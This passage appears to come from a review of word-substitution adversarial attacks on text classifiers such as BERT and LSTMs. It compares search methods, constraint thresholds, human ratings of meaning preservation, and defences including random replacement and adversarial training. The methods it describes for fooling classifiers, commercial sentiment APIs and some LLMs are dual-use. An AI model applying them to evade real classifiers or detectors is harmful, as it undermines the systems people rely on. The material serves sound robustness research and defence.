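
With ten attempts against BERT, SEP-Attack succeeded on 70.2% of MR reviews and 58.8% of AG News stories. The best attacks that used 100 queries reached 63.1% and 40.5%. These budgets exclude the work on the substitutes, which took about 245 seconds per Yelp review. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack's success rate was 64.1% against Alibaba's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google's. Against Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5, its success rates on Yelp were between 64.4% and 72.9%.

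Ranking the candidates contributed little. Without it, the success rate against BERT on AG News was still 58.4%. On Yelp, the paper reports that ranking raised the success rate from 92.7% to 99.1%, but its main results give 93.0% for the full attack, which would make the gain only 0.3 points. There was no human check, and some of the published edits change the meaning, such as "good performances" becoming "adequate performances" in a film review.

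*Q-FAKER* (2025) tests transfer attacks under stricter conditions. The attacker knows neither the victim's labels nor its training data, trains the substitute on a different dataset, and generates one sentence for a single attempt.

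## Comparing search methods on the same search space

New attacks usually introduce both a new search method and a new search space. Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods on identical search spaces to separate the effects of the two. In their tests, changing the space usually affected the success rate far more than changing the method.

### How the benchmark works

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for Yelp business reviews, MR film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and LSTM classifiers for Yelp and MR. They used 1,000 examples each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. They built three search spaces, which took substitute words from a counter-fitted embedding, WordNet and HowNet respectively. They tested each search method on all 15 combinations of classifier and search space.

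In every search space, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacks did not change stopwords, and they changed each other word at most once. The edited text also had to be at least 0.9 similar to the original, measured by USE for WordNet and by BERTScore for the other two spaces. In the embedding space, the original word and its substitute also needed a similarity of at least 0.9.

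All the methods score a candidate text as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so the candidate that lowers that probability most scores highest. The methods differ in which texts they score and how many they keep.

Greedy search scores every substitute for every word, makes the best edit, and repeats the process on the edited text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts after each round. The word-ranking methods go through the words in a fixed order, as TextFooler does. Yoo and colleagues ranked words in five ways: by deleting each word, by replacing it with an unknown token, by the PWWS formula, by the size of the gradient, and at random. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm search kept 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, as in the original attacks.

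### How the number of queries grows

Suppose a text has W words with T substitutes each. The table gives each method's order of growth and its value for W = 20 and T = 10. The beam width is b, the population size is p, and the number of rounds is g.

| Search method | Order of queries | 20 words, 10 substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | W × T | 200 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 4,000 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 32,000 |
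| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 |

These figures show how the number of queries grows and are not exact counts. With 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, greedy search needs 20 × 10 = 200 queries in its first round. Each later round has one word fewer to test, so 20 rounds take at most 10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100 queries, not 20 × 200 = 4,000. Ranking by deletion takes 20 queries to order the words and up to 200 to test the substitutes.

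Text length matters most for greedy and beam search. When the text grows from 20 words to 200, the figure for word ranking rises tenfold to 2,000, while the figure for greedy search rises a hundredfold to 400,000. The figure for the genetic algorithm stays at 12,000 because the algorithm edits one word of each text per round, regardless of length.

### Results in the three search spaces

These are the success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

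| Search method | Embedding | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
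| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews in the embedding space, 63.2% in the WordNet space and 93.2% in the HowNet space. The differences between search methods within any one space are much smaller. Changing words in random order in the HowNet space succeeded more often than particle swarm search in the embedding space, and it used 279 queries instead of 20,279.

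The search spaces differ in their constraints as well as their sources of substitutes. Yoo and colleagues applied the word-similarity constraint only in the embedding space, because words from HowNet and WordNet may not have a vector there. So the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the dictionaries and how much from the constraint.

They also don't show how many of the extra successes were valid, because Yoo and colleagues did not ask people to check the texts. The automatic scores don't reveal invalid texts either. For greedy search on these reviews, average USE similarity was between 0.943 and 0.948 in all three spaces, even though HowNet can replace one food with another. When Zang and colleagues had people check the output of their HowNet attack, many edited reviews no longer clearly fit their original label.

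The choice of search method affected the success rate much more in some tests than in others. Ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of MR reviews against BERT in the HowNet space, compared with 78.6% for greedy search and 82.4% for particle swarm search. On SNLI in the embedding space, the success rates of all ten versions of the search methods were between 18.3% and 20.1%.

Beam search with a width of 8 and particle swarm search had the highest success rates overall. Particle swarm search averaged 1.2 points higher than beam search, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. Almost all of the difference in success rate came from the long Yelp reviews. On MR and SNLI, the two methods had nearly the same success rates.

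The genetic algorithm did worse than this beam search, using more queries in 11 of the 15 tests and achieving a higher success rate in only one, by 0.4 points. PWWS usually beat the simpler rankings, but it used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 tests, and greedy search succeeded slightly more often on average.

Methods with similar success rates can also differ in how many words they change. Yoo and colleagues compared reviews that every method had attacked successfully. For BERT on Yelp in the embedding space, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, particle swarm search 6.6% and ranking by deletion 6.9%. Greedy and beam search test every possible one-word replacement before making a second, so if one replacement is enough, they find it. A ranking method may change several other words first.

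### What happens when the order is random

The random-order method still picks the highest-scoring substitute for each word, so comparing against it isolates the effect of ranking the words. In the embedding space, ranking by deletion beat random order by 3.8 points on Yelp and 0.2 on SNLI, but trailed it by 0.6 on MR. In the HowNet space, the ranking added 19.6 points on Yelp.

Jin and colleagues had found a much larger effect for TextFooler, but their random version replaced only as many words as the ranked one had. The benchmark's random version can continue through the whole text, so starting with the right word matters less. The order can still matter because unhelpful early edits use up some of the change that the sentence constraint allows.

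*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) measured how many neighbours words have in the embedding space. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, the average is 0.72 per word. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, and the other constraints remove some of those. These attacks therefore had far fewer substitutes per word than the ten in the worked example, which is why greedy search needed only 35 queries for a successful attack on an MR review.

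With so few choices, a careful search has little to find. Berger and colleagues tested a method that picks both the word and its substitute at random, keeps the edit if it helps, and continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit. They also removed all the constraints to see what would happen in a very large space. The results for BERT on MR were:

| Search method | Success with constraints | Success without constraints | Words changed without constraints |
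|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 100.0% | 9.2% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 99.8% | 16.4% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Repeated random choice | 17.3% | 98.7% | 37.5% |

Repeated random choice matched ranking by deletion in the constrained space, though it had the advantage of being able to change the same word more than once. Without constraints, random choice needed about 16 queries per success, while greedy search needed 1,112.

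Berger and colleagues conclude that these tests are too easy for research on search methods, because the constraints leave too few options and the models are too easy to fool without constraints. The success rates support that conclusion better than the number of words changed does. In the unconstrained test, random choice changed four times as many words as greedy search, so a good search method still preserves more of the original text even when nearly every method succeeds.

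### Results with a limited number of queries

The averages in the benchmark's main results come from attacks with no query limit. Yoo and colleagues also measured how many attacks had succeeded after a given number of queries, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI.

On the two review datasets, word ranking reached a fairly high success rate with few queries. Greedy and beam search overtook it as the number of queries grew, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search lagged behind. With the fewest queries, random order and gradient ranking did better than ranking by deletion, which uses one query per word before it tries an edit. On a 152-word review, an attacker limited to 100 queries would run out before finishing the ranking.

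On SNLI, ranking often wasted queries. In the embedding space, successful attacks took an average of 7 queries with greedy search and 22 with ranking by deletion. The ranking spends queries even on words for which the constraints allow no substitutes, which greedy search skips.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. Speed matters especially in adversarial training, because developers need thousands of attacked texts. An attacker who doesn't mind a slower search can also use beam search or particle swarm search on long texts.

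### Giving TextFooler's constraints to the genetic algorithm

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, which could suggest that ranking words is the better search method. Morris and colleagues tested this by running both search methods with the same constraints against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews. They then repeated the comparison with much stricter constraints, set to match human judgements of meaning.

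| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm did better under both sets of constraints, which reverses the ranking that the original papers implied. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. However, the genetic algorithm needed 42 times as many queries with TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many with the strict ones.

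The difference was also small. Under the strict constraints, it was 1.4 points, or about 14 reviews in 1,000, which could be due to chance. Tightening the constraints lowered both methods' success rates by more than 80 points.

These results are compatible with the benchmark, where the genetic algorithm usually beat ranking by deletion but lost to beam search. TextFooler's greedy search goes down a fixed list of words and keeps the best substitute for each, whereas the benchmark's plain greedy search reconsiders every word after each edit. The plain greedy search matched or came close to the genetic algorithm in most tests with far fewer queries.

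### Submodularity and the guarantee for greedy search

There is a mathematical reason why greedy search might do well. Let f(S) be the highest score that an attacker can reach by changing only the words in the set S. This function is submodular if changing another word helps less when the attacker has already changed more words:

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

whenever B contains all the words in A and i is a word outside B. In other words, edits have diminishing returns.

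If f is submodular, greedy search has a guarantee. Suppose it chooses k words, and S* is the best possible set of k words. Then

f(greedy) − f(∅) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × [f(S*) − f(∅)],

where f(∅) is the score of the original text and 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain without trying every combination of words.

Suppose greedy search is still a distance D below the best possible score. Adding all k words of the best set would close that gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each word separately must total at least D, so at least one word closes at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy search picks the word with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k remains, which is less than 1/e. With five words, that is 0.8^5, or 33%, so greedy search gets at least 67% of the best possible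 gain.

The guarantee applies to the score and doesn't ensure a wrong label. Suppose a review starts with a score of 0.05 and the best five replacements would raise it to 0.65. Greedy search is only guaranteed to reach 0.05 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.45. With two labels, the score has to pass 0.5, so greedy search could fail even though a successful attack exists. The guarantee also doesn't cover TextFooler, which ranks the words once and doesn't compare the remaining gains again.

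*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that f is submodular for two simplified text classifiers. One is a convolutional network, which passes filters over short windows of words and keeps each filter's largest response. The proof requires non-overlapping windows and a final layer with no negative weights, and it omits the softmax that turns scores into probabilities.

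The other is a recurrent network that reads the words in order and stores what it has read as a single number:

h_t = φ(w h_{t−1} + m · v_t + b).

Here v_t is the vector of word t, h_t is the stored number after that word, and w, m and b are learned weights. The function φ must be non-decreasing and concave (its slope never increases), and w and the output weight must be positive. Each edit that raises the input to φ then moves it to a flatter part of the curve, where the next edit has less effect. Since w is positive, later steps preserve this pattern.

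Classifiers used in practice don't meet these conditions. An LSTM stores hundreds of numbers and has gates that can strengthen or block each one. ReLU, a common choice for φ, is convex. In BERT, every word can change how the model processes every other word.

Diminishing returns can also fail when two words express the same sentiment. In "a superb and wonderful film", either adjective may be enough to keep the label positive. Replacing "superb" alone might raise the score from 0.05 to 0.10, but replacing it once "wonderful" has been replaced might raise it from 0.10 to 0.60 (these figures are invented). A greedy search could overlook both words because replacing either one alone barely raises the score.

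Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may still be approximately submodular, because greedy search did nearly as well as methods that needed more computation. This evidence is indirect because they compared greedy search with other heuristics, not with the best possible attack, and even random choices come close to the best attack when there are few substitutes to choose from. A direct test would measure whether the gain from an edit shrinks as the attacker makes other edits.

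### Whether recent papers hold the search space fixed

Before the benchmark appeared, Ren et al. and Zang et al. had compared only a few search methods using the same substitutes. Other papers had not kept the substitutes the same when comparing methods. Yoo et al.'s most serious example is a 2019 attack by Huangzhao Zhang et al. that uses random sampling. Zhang et al. claimed their attack was better than the genetic attack, which, unlike theirs, required edits to preserve meaning. Yoo et al. could not reproduce the results.

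Studies still don't always compare search methods on the same search space. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, varied how the attack chooses words and, in their main tests, took all the replacements from WordNet. They wanted to avoid using one query for every word of a long text. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) had proposed removing half of the text at a time and keeping the half that mattered more, until one word was left. Finding one word among 200 this way takes about 15 queries, but the attacker has to search again for the next word. Belde and colleagues instead find the most important sentence first and then test the words within it.

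On IMDB reviews, all three methods succeeded against DistilBERT 98% or 99% of the time. Ordinary ranking took 425 queries, BinarySelect 484 and the best sentence-based version 362. The paper reports a reduction of up to 25.82%, but its example compares 362 with BinarySelect's 484. Compared with ordinary ranking, the saving was 15%, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 9%. Against Llama 3, the sentence-based versions saved no queries. All these tests used the same replacement step, so the differences can be attributed to how each method chose the words to replace.

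The label-only comparisons by Liang and colleagues (2026) and Chen and colleagues (2026) standardise less. In each comparison, all attacks had the same number of queries but used their own sources of substitutes.

*WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, compares TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE as complete attacks. TextFooler had the lowest success rate, which the paper attributes to weaker substitutes from its nearest-neighbour search. That may be right, but the attacks also differ in their constraints and in whether they can insert or merge words. The query counts are also hard to interpret, because TextFooler needed more queries than BAE and CLARE on one dataset and fewer on the other.

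To test a new search method, researchers need to keep the substitutes, constraints, victim model, test examples and query budget the same. The constraints include whether the attack compares each edit with the original text or the latest version. To test a new source of substitutes, researchers should keep the search method fixed instead. TextAttack's documentation still warns against comparing its recipes directly and refers readers to Yoo and colleagues' benchmark for an explanation.

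## What happens when the constraints are tightened

TextFooler's high success rates depend on how far its edits may stray from the original text. Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints until human judges agreed, on average, that the edits kept the meaning. On IMDB film reviews, this lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 13.9%.

### How people and a grammar checker rated the edits

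Morris and colleagues collected successful attacks on BERT by TextFooler and on an LSTM by a genetic algorithm. They drew 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten crowd workers rated each one. Workers saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an edited text should average at least 4 ("agree").

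Workers' ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, where 3 means "not sure". Workers often disagreed, and the most popular answer for an example typically had only about five of the ten votes. The ratings also measure meaning, which isn't quite the same as validity.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of handwritten rules. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and wrong verb forms such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

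### From ratings to thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search and candidate words but tightens the constraints. To set the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, compared each group's average answer and chose a minimum of 0.9.

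TextFooler's minimum is 0.5 and the genetic attack's is 0.75. The genetic attack actually limits the distance between word vectors, but for two vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A maximum squared distance of 0.5 is the same as a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75. The new minimum of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum squared distance of 0.2.

To choose the sentence threshold, they fixed the minimum word similarity at 0.9 and ran the attack with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Workers rated 100 examples from each setting and, on average, agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's, because TFAdjusted measures similarity with a BERT model fine-tuned for the purpose instead of USE, and two encoders can give the same pair of sentences different scores.

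Finally, TFAdjusted runs LanguageTool at each step and rejects any candidate that adds an error.

### Success rates with the stricter constraints

The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. Morris and colleagues did not collect ratings for the two entailment datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
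|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

TextFooler's three success rates on reviews exactly match those implied by the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published. The rates therefore probably describe Jin and colleagues' classifiers, while the TFAdjusted figures come from new ones. This doesn't weaken the result, because TextFooler succeeded on 91.1% of MR reviews when Morris and colleagues reran it for their comparison of search methods, so the true drop may be slightly larger.

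Ten randomly chosen attacks on MR show the kind of edit that the new, stricter constraints block. TFAdjusted failed on eight of the ten reviews, including one where TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and another where it changed "beautifully articulated" to "terribly jointed". In one of the other two, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed the phrase to "clever traits" and also fooled the classifier.

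Morris and colleagues also removed each constraint in turn to see which one mattered most. These are the success rates:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

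(The paper gives slightly different MNLI figures for the full attack in its two tables.)

Removing the word-similarity constraint restored most of the attack's success. Without it, the attack can use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours, which is looser than TextFooler's minimum similarity of 0.5. On IMDB, the success rate rose above TextFooler's own, even with the sentence-similarity threshold still at 0.98. Berger and colleagues found that with a minimum word similarity of 0.9, words average less than one neighbour. The word constraint therefore removes most candidates before the other checks can matter.

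These partial versions have no human ratings, so the table can't show how many of the restored successes kept their meaning. The two thresholds may also have rejected different kinds of bad edit. A later study tested each type of filter separately.

### Few of the proposed substitutes are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) first looked at where the substitutes come from. WordNet groups synonyms by word sense, but PWWS pools the groups, so a substitute may match the wrong sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something, but it doesn't fit "I highly recommend it".

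One PWWS attack on AG News changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word in 4,140 successful attacks on BERT, then checked whether the replacement matched that sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the right sense and 75.4% for a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. An appendix gives 16.2% for the right sense, and programs can misidentify senses, so the exact share is uncertain.

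The other common sources did much worse. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and collected 30 candidates for each from counter-fitted embeddings and from BERT. BERT made its predictions both with the original word hidden and with it visible. These are the average numbers of each type among the 30 candidates:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
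|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

For "team", in a story about a private space race, the embedding's candidates included "squad" but also "appliance", "computer" and "chore".

The last row probably exaggerates the problem. Chiang and Lee treat being a WordNet synonym as a minimum requirement for a replacement, but a word that isn't a synonym can still keep the meaning of a particular text. For example, CLARE changed "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", which was the company in the story. Nobody rated the words in this row, so the share of acceptable candidates is unknown, though it could be well above the share of synonyms and still be small.

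An attack's constraints can reject bad candidates, but TextFooler's did almost nothing to select synonyms, judging by the replacements it made in successful attacks on BERT. Synonyms for the right sense made up 0.8% of those replacements, compared with 0.7% of the embedding's candidates in the table. Words of none of the listed types made up about 91% of both.

### What the filters miss

To find out why, Chiang and Lee tested the usual filters on replacements whose type they already knew. For the word-similarity filter, they measured how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embedding separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other types. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

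| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter removes antonyms and unrelated words, which is what counter-fitting is meant to achieve. It rarely removes substitutes that match the wrong sense of a word, because each word has only one vector for all its senses. The last score is below 0.5 because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A higher threshold therefore removes true synonyms before it removes other forms of the same word.

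Sentence encoders had a different weakness. USE measures how much of a text has changed better than whether its meaning has changed. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news story, using one type of replacement at a time, and compared the result with the original. USE similarity fell as the number of replacements grew, but antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did, and right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms had nearly the same effect. Even random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.8 or higher, while many attacks set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower.

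Encoders fine-tuned on a standard set of human similarity ratings were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but they still had trouble with word senses. These encoders are closer to the one Morris and colleagues describe for TFAdjusted, although Chiang and Lee list that attack as using USE.

The grammar checker also missed many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News stories in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Phelps won the gold medal" became "Phelps winning the gold medal". On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per story, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

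TFAdjusted's output contained no new grammatical errors according to LanguageTool, but this was guaranteed because the attack had used LanguageTool to reject candidates. In its successful attacks on BERT with AG News, 43.2% of the replacements were other forms of the original word and only 4.3% were synonyms with the right sense. In one story about Venezuela, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". A high word threshold favours such edits, and the grammar checker often fails to flag them.

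Most readers could still understand these headlines, so the edits may well be valid. They show that the classifier is sensitive to word endings, which is a narrower weakness than the name "synonym substitution" suggests.

### From single replacements to whole attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated how many successful attacks preserve meaning in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of AG News stories and short Yelp reviews, then had crowd workers rate 100 individual word replacements from each attack. Workers saw the changed word highlighted in a short piece of the text and rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 means "somewhat agree".

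| Attack | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did much better when workers saw only the original word and its replacement, with an average rating of 3.83. Its replacements were related to the original words but often didn't fit the context, which agrees with Chiang and Lee's count of replacements with the wrong sense. BAE had the lowest ratings of the four attacks, despite having the highest sentence-similarity threshold.

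To get from replacements to attacks, Hauser and colleagues assumed that an attack preserves meaning only if every replacement does. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words, then

share of attacks that preserve meaning ≈ p(1) q + p(2) q² + p(3) q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Suppose, in an invented example, that 15% of attacks change one word, 10% change two and 75% change five. Then about 4% of all attacks preserve the meaning (3.6% + 0.6% + 0.1%), and most of those change only one word.

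With the actual numbers of changed words, the estimate was also about 4% for TextFooler. It was slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They argue that the true share is probably even lower, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each is acceptable alone. In addition, most of the attacks choose their final replacement for its similarity, so the earlier ones are probably worse than the average.

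The true share could be higher, however. In a one-word attack, the only replacement is the final one, so it should be better than average, and these attacks contribute most of the total. Acceptable replacements may also cluster in certain texts. In the extreme case, where either all or none of the replacements in a text are acceptable, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would preserve the meaning, so about three quarters still would not. That weaker conclusion doesn't assume that replacements are independent, but it does depend on a sample of 100 replacements and on the choice of 5 as the passing score.

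The estimate also concerns whether an edited text keeps its meaning, not whether it keeps its label. When Jin and colleagues had people label film reviews edited by TextFooler, 92% received the same label as the original. A review with several slightly wrong words can fail the test of meaning and still be clearly negative.

### Tightening the constraints gradually

Hauser and colleagues thought the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 were too strict because workers had accepted some replacements with lower scores. They therefore tried several intermediate settings for TextFooler. They also made its sentence check compare each candidate with the original text instead of the latest edited version. The success rates against BERT were:

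| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity (USE) | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the latest version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

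TextFooler's published sentence check lowered its success rate on AG News by less than four points. When the check compared each altered text with the original instead of with the previous version, the success rate fell by a further 60 points at the same thresholds. Much of TextFooler's reported success therefore depended on letting small changes accumulate.

The other attacks had no word-similarity constraint, and adding TextFooler's lenient minimum of 0.5 prevented most of their successes. On AG News, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE. BAE had almost no candidate words left, because few were predicted by BERT, close to the original word in the embedding and similar enough in context to pass the USE check.

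### Training on random replacements

Attacks also tend to insert words that are rare in the classifier's training data. In the AG News attacks, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements only 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore suspected that classifiers were failing because the edited texts were unlike their training data.

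Their defence adds similar texts to each batch during training. It uses the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most and replaces them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, leaving stopwords alone. Because attacks favour distant neighbours, it chooses a neighbour v for a word w with probability proportional to 1 − cos(w, v). If three neighbours have cosine similarities to w of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their chances are 11%, 33% and 56%.

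The second step takes place when the classifier is in use. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, adds up the classifier's scores for all eight and returns the label with the highest total. A successful attack often relies on a particular combination of words, and the random replacements break up that combination.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy without an attack | TextFooler's success rate |
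|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| AG News | Training step | 94.8% | 52.4% |
| AG News | Both steps | 93.8% | 3.9% |
| Yelp | None | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Yelp | Training step | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Yelp | Both steps | 96.6% | 4.4% |

The first step is more convincing than the second because the attacker searched for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. For the second step, Hauser and colleagues counted how many texts that had already fooled the classifier still did so after the random replacements. An attacker who could query the complete system would look for texts that survived the replacements. Hauser and colleagues expect this to remain difficult because the system's answers would be noisy, but they did not test it.

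They also admit that a text with 40% of its words replaced may not be a valid input, but justify allowing such texts by the freedom that the attacks have. Training a classifier to keep the same label after so many changes could teach it to ignore differences that matter, although its accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed here.

### Conflicting results on adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack's own output instead of random replacements. Jin and colleagues found that it made BERT slightly more robust to TextFooler. Morris and colleagues ran a similar test with TextFooler and TFAdjusted. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 training reviews in MR, and TFAdjusted produced only 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original data, trained five BERT models per set with different random starting points, and found no significant change in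 robustness to either attack.

The results varied considerably between the five models and between passes through the training data. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unedited reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, although there were far fewer of them.

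In the TextAttack paper, by contrast, the LSTM that Morris and colleagues trained on regenerated attacks became much more robust to TextFooler, though its accuracy on unedited reviews fell by 15 points. The protection partly carried over to other attacks, and accuracy under BAE rose from 25.51% to 39.36%. Accuracy under the word version of HotFlip fell from 64.57% to 55.75%, but only because the model made more mistakes before any attack, and HotFlip's success rate dropped from 16% to 10%.

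Training against DeepWordBug's misspellings reduced accuracy on unattacked text less. After 75 passes through the data, it had fallen from 77.30% to 73.16%, while accuracy under DeepWordBug had risen from 23.46% to 44.74%.

Hauser and colleagues compared both ways of using the attack with their own random replacements. The table gives the success rate TextFooler then had against BERT and the time taken to prepare the model.

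| Training | AG News | Time | Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 19 min | 90.5% | 32 min |
| Attacks generated once | 56.2% | 45 h | 95.1% | 57 h |
| Attacks generated during training | 34.5% | 160 h | 59.5% | 108 h |
| Random replacements | 52.4% | 5.5 h | 29.8% | 9 h |

Generating attacks once helped on AG News but not on Yelp, even though there were more attacks for Yelp (179,335) than for AG News (103,026). Hauser and colleagues think the Yelp attacks were less useful because the classifier was easier to fool. About 26% of them changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Generating attacks during training helped on both datasets, and the Yelp result might have improved further if the researchers had been able to finish training.

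Part of the conflict therefore comes from using the same name for different experiments. A fixed set of attacks targets the old model's weaknesses, and the new model can have different ones. The methods that kept producing new edits during training had more consistent benefits. But the studies also used different models and amounts of data, and only Morris and colleagues' MR experiment reports results over several random starting points, so none isolates the cause.

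### What strict constraints leave out

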